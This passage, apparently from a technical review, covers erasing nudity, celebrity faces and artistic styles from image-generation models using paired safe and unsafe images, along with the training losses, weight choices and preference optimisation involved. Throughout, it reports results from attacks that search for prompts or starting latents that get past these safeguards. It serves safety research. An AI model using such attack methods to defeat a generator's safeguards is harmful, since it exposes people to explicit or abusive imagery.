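The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The counterpart takes the edited pixel where the mask is 1 and the original pixel where the mask is 0. Values in between blend the two along the edge. Pixels outside the mask are therefore unchanged, but the latents used in training can still differ slightly there because the encoder combines information from neighbouring pixels.

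The same formula applies to celebrities. To erase Taylor Swift, Xiang and colleagues located her face with a celebrity detector and used an image model to redraw it as an invented person. Maps of the edges and depths in the original kept the pose and expression similar. They made six candidates for each of 50 photographs, and Swift was not among the detector's top 20 predictions for any of the 300. They then chose the most natural-looking candidate for each photograph.

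A painting style covers the whole canvas, so there is no region to mask. For Van Gogh's style, Xiang and colleagues redrew each image in full as a realistic scene, again using edge and depth maps to preserve the layout. They made ten realistic versions of each of 100 source images. A painting doesn't fully determine what the real scene looked like, so several realistic versions are reasonable.

Kim and colleagues use a newer kind of editor that follows written instructions. In their method, PAIRed Erasing (PAIR), Stable Diffusion 1.4 first generates 1,100 images of nudity. A classifier called ImageGuard discards the 27 in which it detects no nudity, and the editor puts clothes on the people in the rest. A final filter keeps the 1,000 pairs with the highest structural similarity, a measure of how well two images match pixel by pixel. The preparation takes 83 minutes on one graphics card, compared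 with 24 minutes for the erasure.

| Method and concept | Safe image | What stays the same | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen, nudity | Mosaic over naked areas | The rest of the picture | 100 triplets |
| DUO, nudity | Clothed picture redrawn from a noised copy | Coarse layout | 256 pairs |
| PAIR, nudity | Clothed picture from an instruction-based editor | Most of the scene, subject to a similarity filter | 1,000 pairs |
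| VisualErase, nudity | Clothing painted into a mask | Every pixel outside the mask | 109 pairs |
| VisualErase, Taylor Swift | Invented face | Every pixel outside the mask | 50 pairs |
| VisualErase, Van Gogh | Realistic version of the whole image | Layout and depicted content | 1,000 pairs |

### How many pairs are enough

Park and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 1 to 1,024 and tested each model on Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts. The defence improved noticeably up to about 64 pairs and hardly at all after that. This fits with SafeGen's 100 triplets and VisualErase's 109 nudity pairs, so a small team can inspect every pair by eye.

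However, the test covered only nudity and one attack. All of DUO's unsafe images of nudity came from the same one-word prompt, so the thousandth image may have added little that the first 64 lacked. Adding images would probably have kept helping for longer if they had shown more varied bodies, poses and settings.

Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of images matters by training on five different random sets of 100 triplets. On a large set of prompts based on real pornography, NudeNet found 4,533 exposed body parts in the original model's images and between 27 and 32 after training, depending on the set. The results varied more for harmless pictures of people. In 1,500 such pictures, NudeNet flagged 20 body parts for the original model and between 14 and 28 after training. Random selection therefore seems adequate for nudity, at least when every set comes from the same large collection.

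### Concepts with no single look

Nudity suits this approach because naked bodies look broadly alike and clothing is an obvious replacement. Park and colleagues struggled to erase violence with a single LoRA, a small set of add-on weights that takes little compute to train, and found the training less stable than for nudity. They divided violence into blood, suffering, guns and horror, generated 64 images for each, trained a separate LoRA on each group and merged the four.

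Dividing violence into four groups made it trainable, but the safe counterparts were much looser than those for nudity. For a bleeding man, the safe prompt described a man "in comfort", and for a man with a gun, a man "with peace". It's easy to picture a clothed person, but much less clear what should replace the gun in a picture of a man "with peace". The unsafe prompts for blood, suffering and guns also all specified a man. Some violent images, such as a fistfight or a burning house, might fit none of the four groups.

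The test for violence was also broader than the training data, which covered only four narrow groups. To decide whether an image was violent, Park and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety. DUO blocked violence less completely than nudity. Park and colleagues attribute this to violence being more abstract and complex, and this mismatch between training and test may also have contributed.

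Hate and harassment would probably be even harder. A developer could collect pictures of a particular hate symbol and paint over it, much as VisualErase paints in clothing. But a hateful picture may contain no symbol, such as a caricature or an ordinary scene that is cruel only because of who appears in it. The symbol can also appear for legitimate reasons, as in a history book. Pairs can teach a model about visible differences, but the harm here often depends on context that isn't in the picture.

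Harassment of a named person is partly an exception, since a developer could erase that person's face as Xiang and colleagues erased Taylor Swift's. That takes a set of photographs for each person, so it might work for a few hundred celebrities but not for a teenager whose classmates want to humiliate her. For most hate and harassment, a more realistic plan is to erase a short list of symbols and leave the rest to filters that can assess the request and its context.

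### Faults in the pairs

If a counterpart changes the person's face as well as adding clothes, training teaches the model to make both changes. Faults that vary from pair to pair should partly cancel out, but consistent ones won't. For example, if the editor slightly lightened people's skin whenever it added clothes, the model could learn to do the same.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of bad pairs by replacing some or all of their 1,000 pairs with deliberate mistakes: two copies of the unsafe image, two copies of the safe one, or a pair in the wrong order. The attack success rate rose from 2.67% with clean pairs to 3.33% with 250 bad ones, 4.67% with 500 and 11.33% with all 1,000, which is still far below the unmodified model's 51%. So correct pairs help, but much of the reduction comes from something else. Kim and colleagues point out that PAIR also trains on text descriptions. SafeGen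 trains with an empty prompt and has no text to compensate, so bad pairs could harm it more.

However, SafeGen can cope with an unreliable censoring tool. Li and colleagues asked 82 adults to judge images on which the tool had put mosaics over the nudity it detected, and on average they still considered 45.83% of the images explicit. Some participants found even a well-placed mosaic explicit, so the tool's true miss rate must be lower. The tool also put mosaics on many harmless pictures. In the same study, participants judged only 0.07% of SafeGen's images explicit, even though this tool had prepared its training data.

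Automatic checks on the pairs can also miss problems. A similarity filter gives its highest score to an edit that changed nothing, so the safe image needs a separate check for the forbidden content. DUO runs NudeNet on both images and generates new ones if it finds no nudity in the unsafe image or any in the safe one. NudeNet makes mistakes, but the false alarms that Xiang and colleagues noticed would mostly waste the developer's time here. A missed body part matters more, because it stays bare in the safe image and the model learns to treat it as acceptable.

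Such a gap can also go unnoticed in testing. Park and colleagues use NudeNet both to select their nudity pairs and to score the finished model, and Xiang and colleagues use one celebrity detector for both. Anything the detector can't recognise would be missing from the training data and from the count of failures. Kim and colleagues select with ImageGuard but report scores from both ImageGuard and NudeNet, which is safer. The best check is for a person to look through the pairs, which takes about an hour for 64 or 100 pairs.

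The choice of images also determines what the model learns to treat as unsafe. Li and colleagues found that SafeGen sometimes censored nude sculptures. It got better at telling them apart from explicit images when the researchers added pictures of sculptures and of men in beach shorts to the everyday photographs. If the unsafe images are mostly studio photographs of young, slim women, the model may still be able to draw other naked bodies, or the same bodies in a painting.

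### Images that a developer may not hold

Even lawful explicit images are difficult to work with. Pornography collected from the web shows real people who may never have agreed to this use, which is one reason to generate the images instead. Commercial editing services are often unhelpful. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues asked a GPT-based image service to replace Taylor Swift's face in a photograph, and it rejected the request twice, even when they described the purpose as de-identification. They uploaded no nude images to the service and made all their pairs with openly available models on their own machines.

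Sexual images of children can never be lawful training material for this work. Possessing them is a crime in many countries, and making them with an image generator often is too. Ordinary developers aren't entitled to collect them, generate them or keep edited versions, even for safety purposes. Yet these images are some of the worst material generators produce. Li and colleagues note that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such images from the internet, found thousands of AI-made ones on the dark web.

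Developers can use explicit images of adults instead. Image generators combine things they have learned separately, so a model that can't draw explicit nudity on anyone should be less able to draw it on a child. Developers can also include ordinary photographs of clothed children among the permitted images, to help the model keep drawing children clothed. This reasoning is plausible, but most developers can't test it directly, because a failed test would produce an illegal image. Prompt-based erasure and filters on requests can add protection without requiring any unsafe images.

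Developers should use adult images from the web only if the collection comes with records of the subjects' ages. A generated person has no age to look up, so the only safe rule is to discard any generated image in which the person could pass for under 18.

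## Training the model to redirect unsafe images

Each training pair consists of an unsafe image that the model should stop drawing and a safe one that it should draw instead. Because a diffusion network outputs noise predictions, the developer has to convert each pair into a target prediction. The rest resembles ordinary diffusion training. The developer adds noise to the unsafe image, runs the network on the result, and adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the prediction that leads to the safe image. The prompt that accompanies the image and the choice of which weights to train determine how much the refusal depends on words.

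### From nude to mosaic

In SafeGen, published in 2024, Li and colleagues give the cross-attention layers an empty prompt at every training step and train only the query, key and value matrices of the self-attention layers. They chose these layers over the U-Net's convolutions, which combine only neighbouring positions, because self-attention relates every part of the image to every other part and so should be better at locating a naked body. In their experiments, training only these matrices also worked better than training everything outside cross-attention. However, they used the same training settings for both, and the larger set of weights may have needed different ones.

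In the formulas below, $n$ marks the nude image in a training triplet, $m$ its mosaic version and $b$ the everyday photograph. The nude and the mosaic receive the same noise. One loss trains the network to denoise the nude towards the mosaic:

$$\mathcal{L}_m = \sum_{t}\Big\|\hat\epsilon(z_t^{n}) - \Big(z_T^{n} - z_T^{m} + \sum_{s}\epsilon_s^{n}\Big)\Big\|^2$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction with an empty prompt, $T$ is the last and noisiest step, and $\epsilon_s^{n}$ is the noise added to the nude at step $s$. The other loss is the ordinary training loss on the everyday photographs:

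$$\mathcal{L}_p = \sum_{t}\big\|\hat\epsilon(z_t^{b}) - \epsilon_t^{b}\big\|^2$$

Training minimises $0.1\,\mathcal{L}_m + 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_p$ over 1,000 steps.

In $\mathcal{L}_m$, subtracting one noisy latent from the other cancels the shared noise and leaves only the difference between the two pictures. The target is the true noise plus that difference, so a network that removes both from the noisy nude image produces the mosaic.

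Li and colleagues' derivation is a little loose. It treats noising as plain addition, whereas Stable Diffusion also shrinks the picture as the noise grows, and the printed loss compares each single prediction with a total over all the steps. Applied to one step with the usual mixing formula, the target becomes $\epsilon + \alpha_t(z^n - z^m)$, and the clean-image estimate is then

$$\hat z = (1-\sigma_t)\,z^n + \sigma_t\,z^m$$

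This is almost the mosaic when the latent is almost pure noise, and it approaches the original nude as the noise decreases. If the software works this way, SafeGen has most of its effect in the early steps of generation. That may be enough, since those steps determine what the picture will contain.

SafeGen probably works because the conditional and unconditional predictions use the same self-attention weights, so training with an empty prompt changes both. Li and colleagues instead attribute its success to guidance. They argue that unsafe words lose their effect if the unconditional prediction can no longer clean up a naked body. As evidence, they changed only the unconditional process and found that images from the same prompts became hard to interpret. But at a guidance scale of 7.5, the unconditional prediction has a weight of −6.5, so a mosaic in that prediction alone would push the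 image away from a mosaic.

### What SafeGen removed

Li and colleagues tested SafeGen on four sets of prompts. The first contains the 931 sexual prompts from I2P. They made the next two with SneakyPrompt, a program that searches for wordings that get past safeguards. One uses natural words and the other invented ones. The fourth set, NSFW-56k, contains 56,000 captions that an image-captioning model wrote for real pornographic pictures. The researchers used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in the generated images and reported how much each safeguard reduced the count compared with unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

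| Safeguard | SneakyPrompt, natural words | SneakyPrompt, invented words | I2P, sexual | NSFW-56k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (filtered data) | 64.9% | 54.1% | 47.5% | 66.4% |
| Safety filter on finished images | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.7% | 72.9% |
| ESD | 84.2% | 85.3% | 63.9% | 74.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 81.8% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| SafeGen | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.7% | 99.4% |

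The paper's headline claim, the 99.4% in the last row, is the drop in body parts from 4,533 to 27, so it doesn't mean that 99.4% of attempts failed. The starting count of 4,533 is also small for 56,000 prompts. If it covers all of them, with one image each, at least nine in ten prompts produced no detectable nudity even from the original model. The paper also gives three removal rates for SneakyPrompt's natural-word prompts (98.2%, 92.8% and 99.0%), at least partly because the experiments used different numbers of prompts and images. All three are well above ESD's 84.2%, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

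SafeGen seems to remove more of the image than its training pairs do. In the pairs, the mosaic covers only the naked areas. Yet on NSFW-56k the CLIP score fell from 26.61 to 17.16, and Li and colleagues contrast SafeGen's "complete image moderation" with methods that draw clothes. A user whose innocent prompt triggers the refusal probably gets very little of the requested picture. Scores for ordinary prompts changed much less. On COCO captions, the CLIP score was 24.33, compared with 24.56 for the original model, and FID was 20.31, compared with 20.05.

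Giving the mosaic loss more weight didn't help. With equal weights, the removal rate was 98.6%, about the same as the 99.0% at the chosen setting, but the images for ordinary captions looked less like the reference photographs (0.839 on LPIPS, up from 0.789). The five removal rates that Li and colleagues report go up and down as the mosaic loss gains weight, though they describe a rising trend.

All four test sets consist of prompts. SafeGen trains without text, but Li and colleagues don't report whether someone could recover nudity from the trained model without text, and Xiang and colleagues leave SafeGen out of their text-free comparison.

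### Computing the target exactly

VisualErase (October 2026) uses a target that leads to the safe counterpart at every noise level. Xiang and colleagues encode the unsafe image and its counterpart as latents $z_{\text{src}}$ and $z_{\text{ref}}$, and add noise to the unsafe one:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_{\text{src}} + \sigma_t\epsilon$$

Setting the clean-image estimate $(z_t - \sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$ equal to $z_{\text{ref}}$ and solving for $\hat\epsilon$ gives the redirection target:

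$$\epsilon_{\text{redir}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(z_{\text{src}} - z_{\text{ref}})$$

Substituting the definition of $z_t$ gives the second form. Like SafeGen's target, it is the true noise plus the difference between the pictures, but the factor $\alpha_t/\sigma_t$ scales the difference correctly for each noise level.

Take a single number from the latent, with a value of 1.0 in the unsafe image and 0.2 in the counterpart. Let $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and the noise $\epsilon = 0.5$. The noisy value is

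$$z_t = 0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$$

A perfect ordinary denoiser would predict 0.5 and recover $(1.1 - 0.3)/0.8 = 1.0$, which is the unsafe image. The redirection target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{redir}} = \frac{1.1 - 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.6} \approx 1.567$$

If the network predicts 1.567, the estimate is $(1.1 - 0.6 \times 1.567)/0.8 = 0.2$, which equals the counterpart. SafeGen's target, in the single-step form above, would be $0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.14$, which would give an estimate of 0.52 instead.

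Where the two latents agree, their difference is zero, so the target is the true noise. In a nudity pair, the two images differ only in the added clothing, so most of the latent gets ordinary diffusion training. For a Van Gogh painting and its realistic version, nearly the whole latent differs.

The formula also determines which noise levels matter most. Rearranging it gives

$$\|\hat\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{redir}}\|^2 = \frac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\|\hat z - z_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

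The loss weights an error in the picture by about 0.06 when the picture is mostly noise ($\alpha_t = 0.24$, $\sigma_t = 0.97$) and by 24 when it is nearly finished ($\alpha_t = 0.98$, $\sigma_t = 0.2$). The strongest signal early in training should therefore come from nearly finished unsafe images, which the original model would complete almost perfectly but the new model has to replace.

ESD, by contrast, builds its target from the frozen model's response to a word, so the target's quality depends on the word chosen. VisualErase computes its target from two pictures, so the target doesn't depend on what the original model associates with "nudity" or "Van Gogh". But the target doesn't determine which prompt the network should receive during training.

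### Training with the prompt and without it

At each step, Xiang and colleagues run the network twice on the same noisy latent, once with the image's own prompt $c$ and once with the empty prompt $\varnothing$. Both runs have the same target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{redir}}\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uncond}} = \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \epsilon_{\text{redir}}\|^2$$

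$\epsilon_\theta$ is the network in training. Each loss has a weight of 0.5. A third one, the retention loss, uses the safe counterpart, to which Xiang and colleagues add noise in the same way. The trained network's prediction for it, $\hat\epsilon_{\text{new}}$, should match $\hat\epsilon_{\text{old}}$, the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|\hat\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

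Both networks receive the same prompt, which is either $c$ or the empty one, with equal probability. The retention loss has a weight of 1, so the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{uncond}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

For styles and celebrities, training takes 1,000 updates with four examples in each.

SafeGen's second loss serves a similar purpose but uses unrelated photographs. It trains the network to predict the noise in them correctly, which could shift how the model depicts people towards those particular photographs. VisualErase's retention loss only penalises change and needs no extra images. The clothed counterparts are also a demanding test of precision, because the network must leave each one unchanged while adding clothes to the image it closely resembles.

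To find out what each loss contributes, Xiang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style using different combinations of the losses. They then attacked the resulting models with TINA+, a test that uses no prompt and searches for starting latents from which the model redraws the erased content.

| Training | Text-free recovery | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 76% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
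| With the prompt only | 66% | 16.0 | 26.8 |
| With the empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, plus retention | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 |

Training with the empty prompt almost eliminated text-free recovery, while training with the prompt barely reduced it. The test has about 50 cases, so the difference between 2% and 0% is a single image. By this measure, adding the conditional loss to the unconditional one makes almost no difference. The conditional loss may still be needed against ordinary prompts and prompt attacks, but Xiang and colleagues don't report those results for each combination of losses.

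The conditional loss improved image quality, lowering FID from 25.3 to 22.0, probably because guidance magnifies any gap that training opens between the conditional and unconditional predictions. Retention lowered FID much further, to 14.7, close to the original model's 14.0, without restoring any of the erased style.

### Why unsafe images don't free the refusal from text

The model trained only with prompts learned from 1,000 image pairs, each with an exact target, so its training would usually be called image-based erasure. Yet TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases, not far below the rate for a model with no erasure.

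The reason is that the network receives two inputs, a noisy picture and a prompt, and during that training the unsafe pictures always came with their own prompts. The network could reduce its loss by learning to redirect when the prompt mentions Van Gogh, and nothing in the loss penalised it for continuing to draw swirling skies when the prompt was empty. Some of the training carries over because the same weights process pictures with and without captions, but evidently not much.

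Other methods use images in ways that leave the same gap. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) gives the network pictures of the unwanted concept as a second condition alongside the text, through an extra set of cross-attention keys and values. The picture then works rather like a more detailed prompt. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains on pairs of unsafe and safe images much like VisualErase's, but its loss evaluates both images under the prompt that produced the unsafe one. This deliberately aims the change at the context in which the unsafe image arises, but it also means the loss never directly trains the prediction for an empty prompt.

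The prompts the network receives when the developer computes the loss are a better guide to whether a refusal depends on text than the source of the training data, which is little help. Even VisualErase covers only two prompts per image, the image's own prompt and the empty one. The empty prompt is still a text input, because the text encoder turns it into a fixed embedding like any other. Whether the refusal extends to the millions of other prompts depends on which weights the training changes.

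### Which weights to train

Xiang and colleagues repeated the Van Gogh experiment with the full objective, varying which weights they trained. They tested each model with TINA+ and the prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Trained weights | Millions of weights | UnlearnDiffAtk | Text-free recovery | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 19.2 | 2% | 46% | 21.1 |
| All cross-attention | 44.0 | 0% | 2% | 17.4 |
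| All self-attention | 49.6 | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| All attention | 93.5 | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Everything outside cross-attention | 815.4 | 2% | 0% | 14.5 |
| All linear and convolutional weights | 859.3 | 0% | 0% | 14.4 |

UCE and RECE edit only the cross-attention key and value matrices. When only these matrices were trained in this experiment, TINA+ still recovered the style in 46% of cases, even though the training used image pairs, an exact target and the empty prompt. This is probably because the token embeddings of an empty prompt are the same for every picture, so training these matrices can only replace one fixed set of keys and values with another. The queries, which carry the information about what the picture shows, come from matrices that don't change. Training all the cross-attention weights, including the query matrices, reduced recovery to 2%.

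Training only the self-attention layers has the opposite weakness. It stopped text-free recovery and gave the best FID in the table, which supports Li and colleagues' choice of layers for SafeGen. But UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded in 6% of cases. Attack prompts enter through the cross-attention layers, which this training left unchanged.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because 6% of 50 cases is only three images. Even a result of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The 46% for keys and values is far outside that range, but the gaps of one to three images elsewhere in the table could be chance. Xiang and colleagues chose to train all the attention weights for styles and celebrities. Training every linear and convolutional weight did equally well against both attacks and had a slightly better FID, so the main advantage of their choice is that it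 changes 89% fewer weights.

That choice was not enough for nudity. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of poses, bodies and compositions. Training all the attention weights for 5,000 updates resulted in a text-free recovery rate of 6.8%. Training everything outside cross-attention lowered the rate to 0.8% but raised FID from 15.5 to 16.7.

They therefore looked for the weights that matter most. They ran the unmodified network over the 109 nudity pairs four times and averaged the size of each weight's gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the redirection loss. They then trained only the top 10% of the weights outside cross-attention. After every update they reset the rest to their original values, because the optimiser shrinks all weights slightly even when their gradients are zero. This version had 0% text-free recovery and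 an FID of 15.5. When they ranked the weights separately on two halves of the pairs, 83% of the weights selected in either ranking were selected in both, so the choice doesn't depend much on particular images.

The 0% may be slightly optimistic, because Xiang and colleagues compared six settings on the same test that produced their main result, and there was no trend across the settings that trained 50%, 25% and 10% of the weights (0%, 0.8% and 0%). The figure also depends on the judge. Text-free recovery for the same model was 19.5% when measured with NudeNet, although Xiang and colleagues found no recognisable explicit nudity in those images.

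### Newer generators

Xiang and colleagues tested VisualErase only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose design is no longer typical. *EraseAnything++* (2026) describes the field's move from U-Nets that predict noise to transformers trained by flow matching, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. FLUX has 12 billion weights, about 14 times as many as the linear and convolutional layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net. Adapting image-based erasure to such a model means changing the training target, which weights to train, and perhaps the role of the empty prompt.

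The target is the easy part. A model of this kind mixes picture and noise as $z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - z$. Its clean-image estimate is $z_t - t\,\hat v$. Setting that equal to the counterpart gives

$$v_{\text{redir}} = \frac{z_t - z_{\text{ref}}}{t}$$

If $t = 0.6$ and the picture values and noise stay the same, the noisy value is 0.7, the target is 0.833, and the estimate is again 0.2.

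ESD's original software is incompatible with FLUX because it works on predicted noise, while FLUX predicts velocity. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) leaves ESD out of its FLUX experiments for this reason. But a few lines of algebra adapt ESD's loss to velocities. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), EraseAnything, an erasure method for FLUX, uses a version of the loss adapted in this way.

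The choice of weights is harder to carry over to newer transformers. In a U-Net, separate cross-attention layers bring the text into the image, and information flows only in that direction. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that the newer models join the text and image tokens into one sequence and let every token attend to every other. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) divides the attention matrix into four blocks: text to text, text to image, image to text and image to image. The image-to-image block does roughly what self-attention did in the U-Net, and the prompt affects the picture through the block in which image queries attend to text keys. But both blocks belong to the same layer, and each image token's attention weights add up to one across text and image together,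 so a change that makes image tokens attend more to each other reduces their attention to the prompt.

A developer can still partly separate the two. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) notes that these layers keep separate query, key and value matrices for text and for images, so a developer could train only the image matrices. This would be the closest equivalent of SafeGen, but the separation would be looser than in the U-Net, because the same image queries are compared with both text and image keys, and text tokens also attend to the image's keys and values. The same change could therefore affect results on I2P-style prompts and text-free tests in ways that the Van Gogh table doesn't predict.

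In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embeddings of an empty prompt stay the same throughout generation. In the newer models, the shared sequence lets every layer update the prompt's tokens with information from the image, so even an empty prompt's tokens can carry a partial description of the picture from one layer to the next. Only an experiment could show how this changes the effect of training under the empty prompt. The training might have a wider effect than it did in the U-Net, because it would also reach these text pathways, or the model might learn to refuse only when the text tokens begin from their empty state.

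Models distilled for speed pose a separate problem. *SafeRoPE* (2026) notes that the openly available FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-schnell are both distilled from FLUX.1-pro. Schnell needs only about five steps. Distillation trains a model to imitate a slower one, and the imitation can include the effect of guidance. If the sampler no longer subtracts an unconditional prediction, training both branches together would no longer help guidance, though the unconditional branch would still matter for generation without a prompt.

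Patel and colleagues found that losses based on noise error work poorly on few-step models. In standard diffusion, the error in the noise and the error in the clean-image estimate differ only by the factor $\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$, so reducing one reduces the other. Some few-step models compute their clean image differently, as a weighted sum of the noisy latent and the usual estimate, so this relationship no longer holds. VisualErase's target could be recalculated for the new formula, but Patel and colleagues found that a loss on the clean image itself also erased poorly. They argue that it does nothing to keep the model's predictions consistent at neighbouring noise levels, which few-step generation relies on. Their own loss measures this consistency directly.

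Erasing the concept before distillation would avoid the difficulty, but the erasure might not survive distillation, which also takes a lot of computing time. Patel and colleagues cite 32 hours on an A100 processor for one distillation method, compared with about 15 minutes on a smaller processor to train the few-step model directly.

Most published erasure methods for the new transformers still work from prompts. EraseAnything suppresses attention at the tokens that name the concept. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model to supply velocities for an unsafe prompt and a safe one, and trains the model away from the unsafe velocity and towards the safe one. On one set of nudity prompts, GEM's rate of unsafe images was 17 percentage points lower than EraseFlow's, the previous best method. Grebe and colleagues also found that earlier adaptations for these models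 either failed to remove harmful content reliably or removed too much.

EraseFlow, for example, generates a picture from a safe prompt, then trains the model to follow the same path when the prompt is unsafe, so the model learns from safe pictures with unsafe words. VisualErase instead trains on unsafe pictures, with and without words. The latents used to start a text-free test also lead to unsafe pictures. The Van Gogh results suggest that a method that never trains on such pictures could do well against prompts and still leave the concept recoverable. Published results on FLUX don't yet show whether this happens, or whether training with pairs and an empty prompt would fix it.

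Autoregressive image models need a different approach because they build a picture as a sequence of tokens, each predicted from the ones before. They have no noise to predict and no clean-image estimate to redirect. The nearest equivalent is *EAR* (2025), which trains the Janus-Pro model with a loss that compares image patches of the unwanted concept with those of a substitute. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) reports that erasure methods for diffusion models don't transfer well to models that draw an image at increasing resolutions. Its method adds visual tokens during training to stop early errors from accumulating, and combines an erasure loss with one that preserves other content.

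Neither approach is mature. *Obliviate* (2026) objects that the multi-resolution method doesn't apply to most current autoregressive models, which generate one patch after another, and *SACE* (2026) judges that existing methods perform poorly even on multi-resolution models. Image pairs could in principle supply a safe token for every position in an unsafe picture, but training on single positions may not prepare the model for the sequences it would produce. Once it has drawn the first few safe tokens, the rest of the unsafe picture no longer matches them.

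## Training with preferences and rewards

Redirection needs an exact target for every unsafe image, whereas preference training only needs the developer to supply two images and mark one as better. In reward training, the model generates its own images and a program scores them, so the developer doesn't have to prepare any. Both methods leave the model more ways to satisfy the training signal than redirection does, and some of those ways are useless or unsafe.

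### From a ranking to a loss

Preference training starts from a reward $r(x)$, a number that measures how good an image $x$ is. In the standard model of preferences, the probability that a judge prefers a safe image $x^+$ to an unsafe image $x^-$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a large gap gives a probability near 1. The developer wants a generator that earns high rewards but stays close to the original model. The best compromise between these aims is

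$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. According to *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), $\beta$ controls how strictly training anchors the new model to the old one. With a small $\beta$, the reward dominates. But the formula only reweights what the old model could already draw, so an image with a finite reward never reaches a probability of exactly zero.

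Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues developed for language models, avoids fitting a separate reward. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} + \beta\log Z$. The term with $Z$ is the same for both images, so it cancels in the preference probability. This leaves only the generator's probabilities, which the developer can train on directly.

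A diffusion model can't easily supply these probabilities, because the same finished image could come from a vast number of denoising paths. Wallace and colleagues solved this in Diffusion-DPO by using the denoising error instead. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this error as a proxy for the likelihood. The developer adds noise to each image and measures how much the squared error has changed since training began:

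$$d = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

A negative $d$ means that the new model denoises the image better than the old one did. The loss for a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{unsafe}})\big)$$

Training reduces this loss by lowering the error on the safe image and raising it on the unsafe one. Park and colleagues built DUO (NeurIPS 2024) on this loss and describe DUO as the first use of preference optimisation for erasure.

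Inside the bracket for the unsafe image, Park and colleagues' printed formula mistakenly adds the original model's error instead of subtracting it. Their explanation below the formula uses the correct minus sign. *ColorFLUX* (2026), which uses Diffusion-DPO for another purpose, also has a minus sign there, and *BideDPO* (2025) gives an equivalent formula without the inner bracket. Before training, the model should have a preference probability of 0.5. If someone copied the plus sign into software, then with a $\beta$ of 500 and an original error of 0.05 on the unsafe image, the probability would start at $\sigma(50)$, which is so close to 1 that training would change almost nothing.

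### What β does

If training has lowered the error on the safe image by 0.001 and raised the error on the unsafe image by 0.002, then $d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{unsafe}} = -0.003$. The preference probability is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$ with $\beta = 500$ and $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$ with $\beta = 100$.

The strength of the training signal is proportional to one minus this probability. With $\beta = 500$, the signal has dropped to 36% of its initial strength, compared with 85% with $\beta = 100$. A low $\beta$ therefore keeps the signal strong for longer and changes the model more. With $\beta = 100$, the gap between the two errors would have to be five times as large for the probability to reach 0.82.

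As $\beta$ approaches zero, this restraint disappears, and training keeps raising one error and lowering the other. Park and colleagues found that the model's images then deteriorated and unrelated concepts changed.

In their main experiments, the learning rate changed along with $\beta$. Because $\beta$ multiplies the initial gradient, they divided the learning rate by the same factor, so the run with $\beta = 500$ had a fifth of the learning rate of the run with $\beta = 100$. But they used Adam, an optimiser that already divides each weight's gradient by its recent size. Multiplying the loss by five should barely affect Adam's steps, so the runs with a high $\beta$ probably took smaller steps throughout. The lower learning rate may cause some of the gentler effect that they attribute to $\beta$.

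A more basic weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the error rises by 0.001 on the safe image and by 0.004 on the unsafe one, the gap is again 0.003 and the preference probability is again 0.82, although the model has become worse at drawing both. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) criticizes Diffusion-DPO in general for not guaranteeing that the error on the preferred image will fall.

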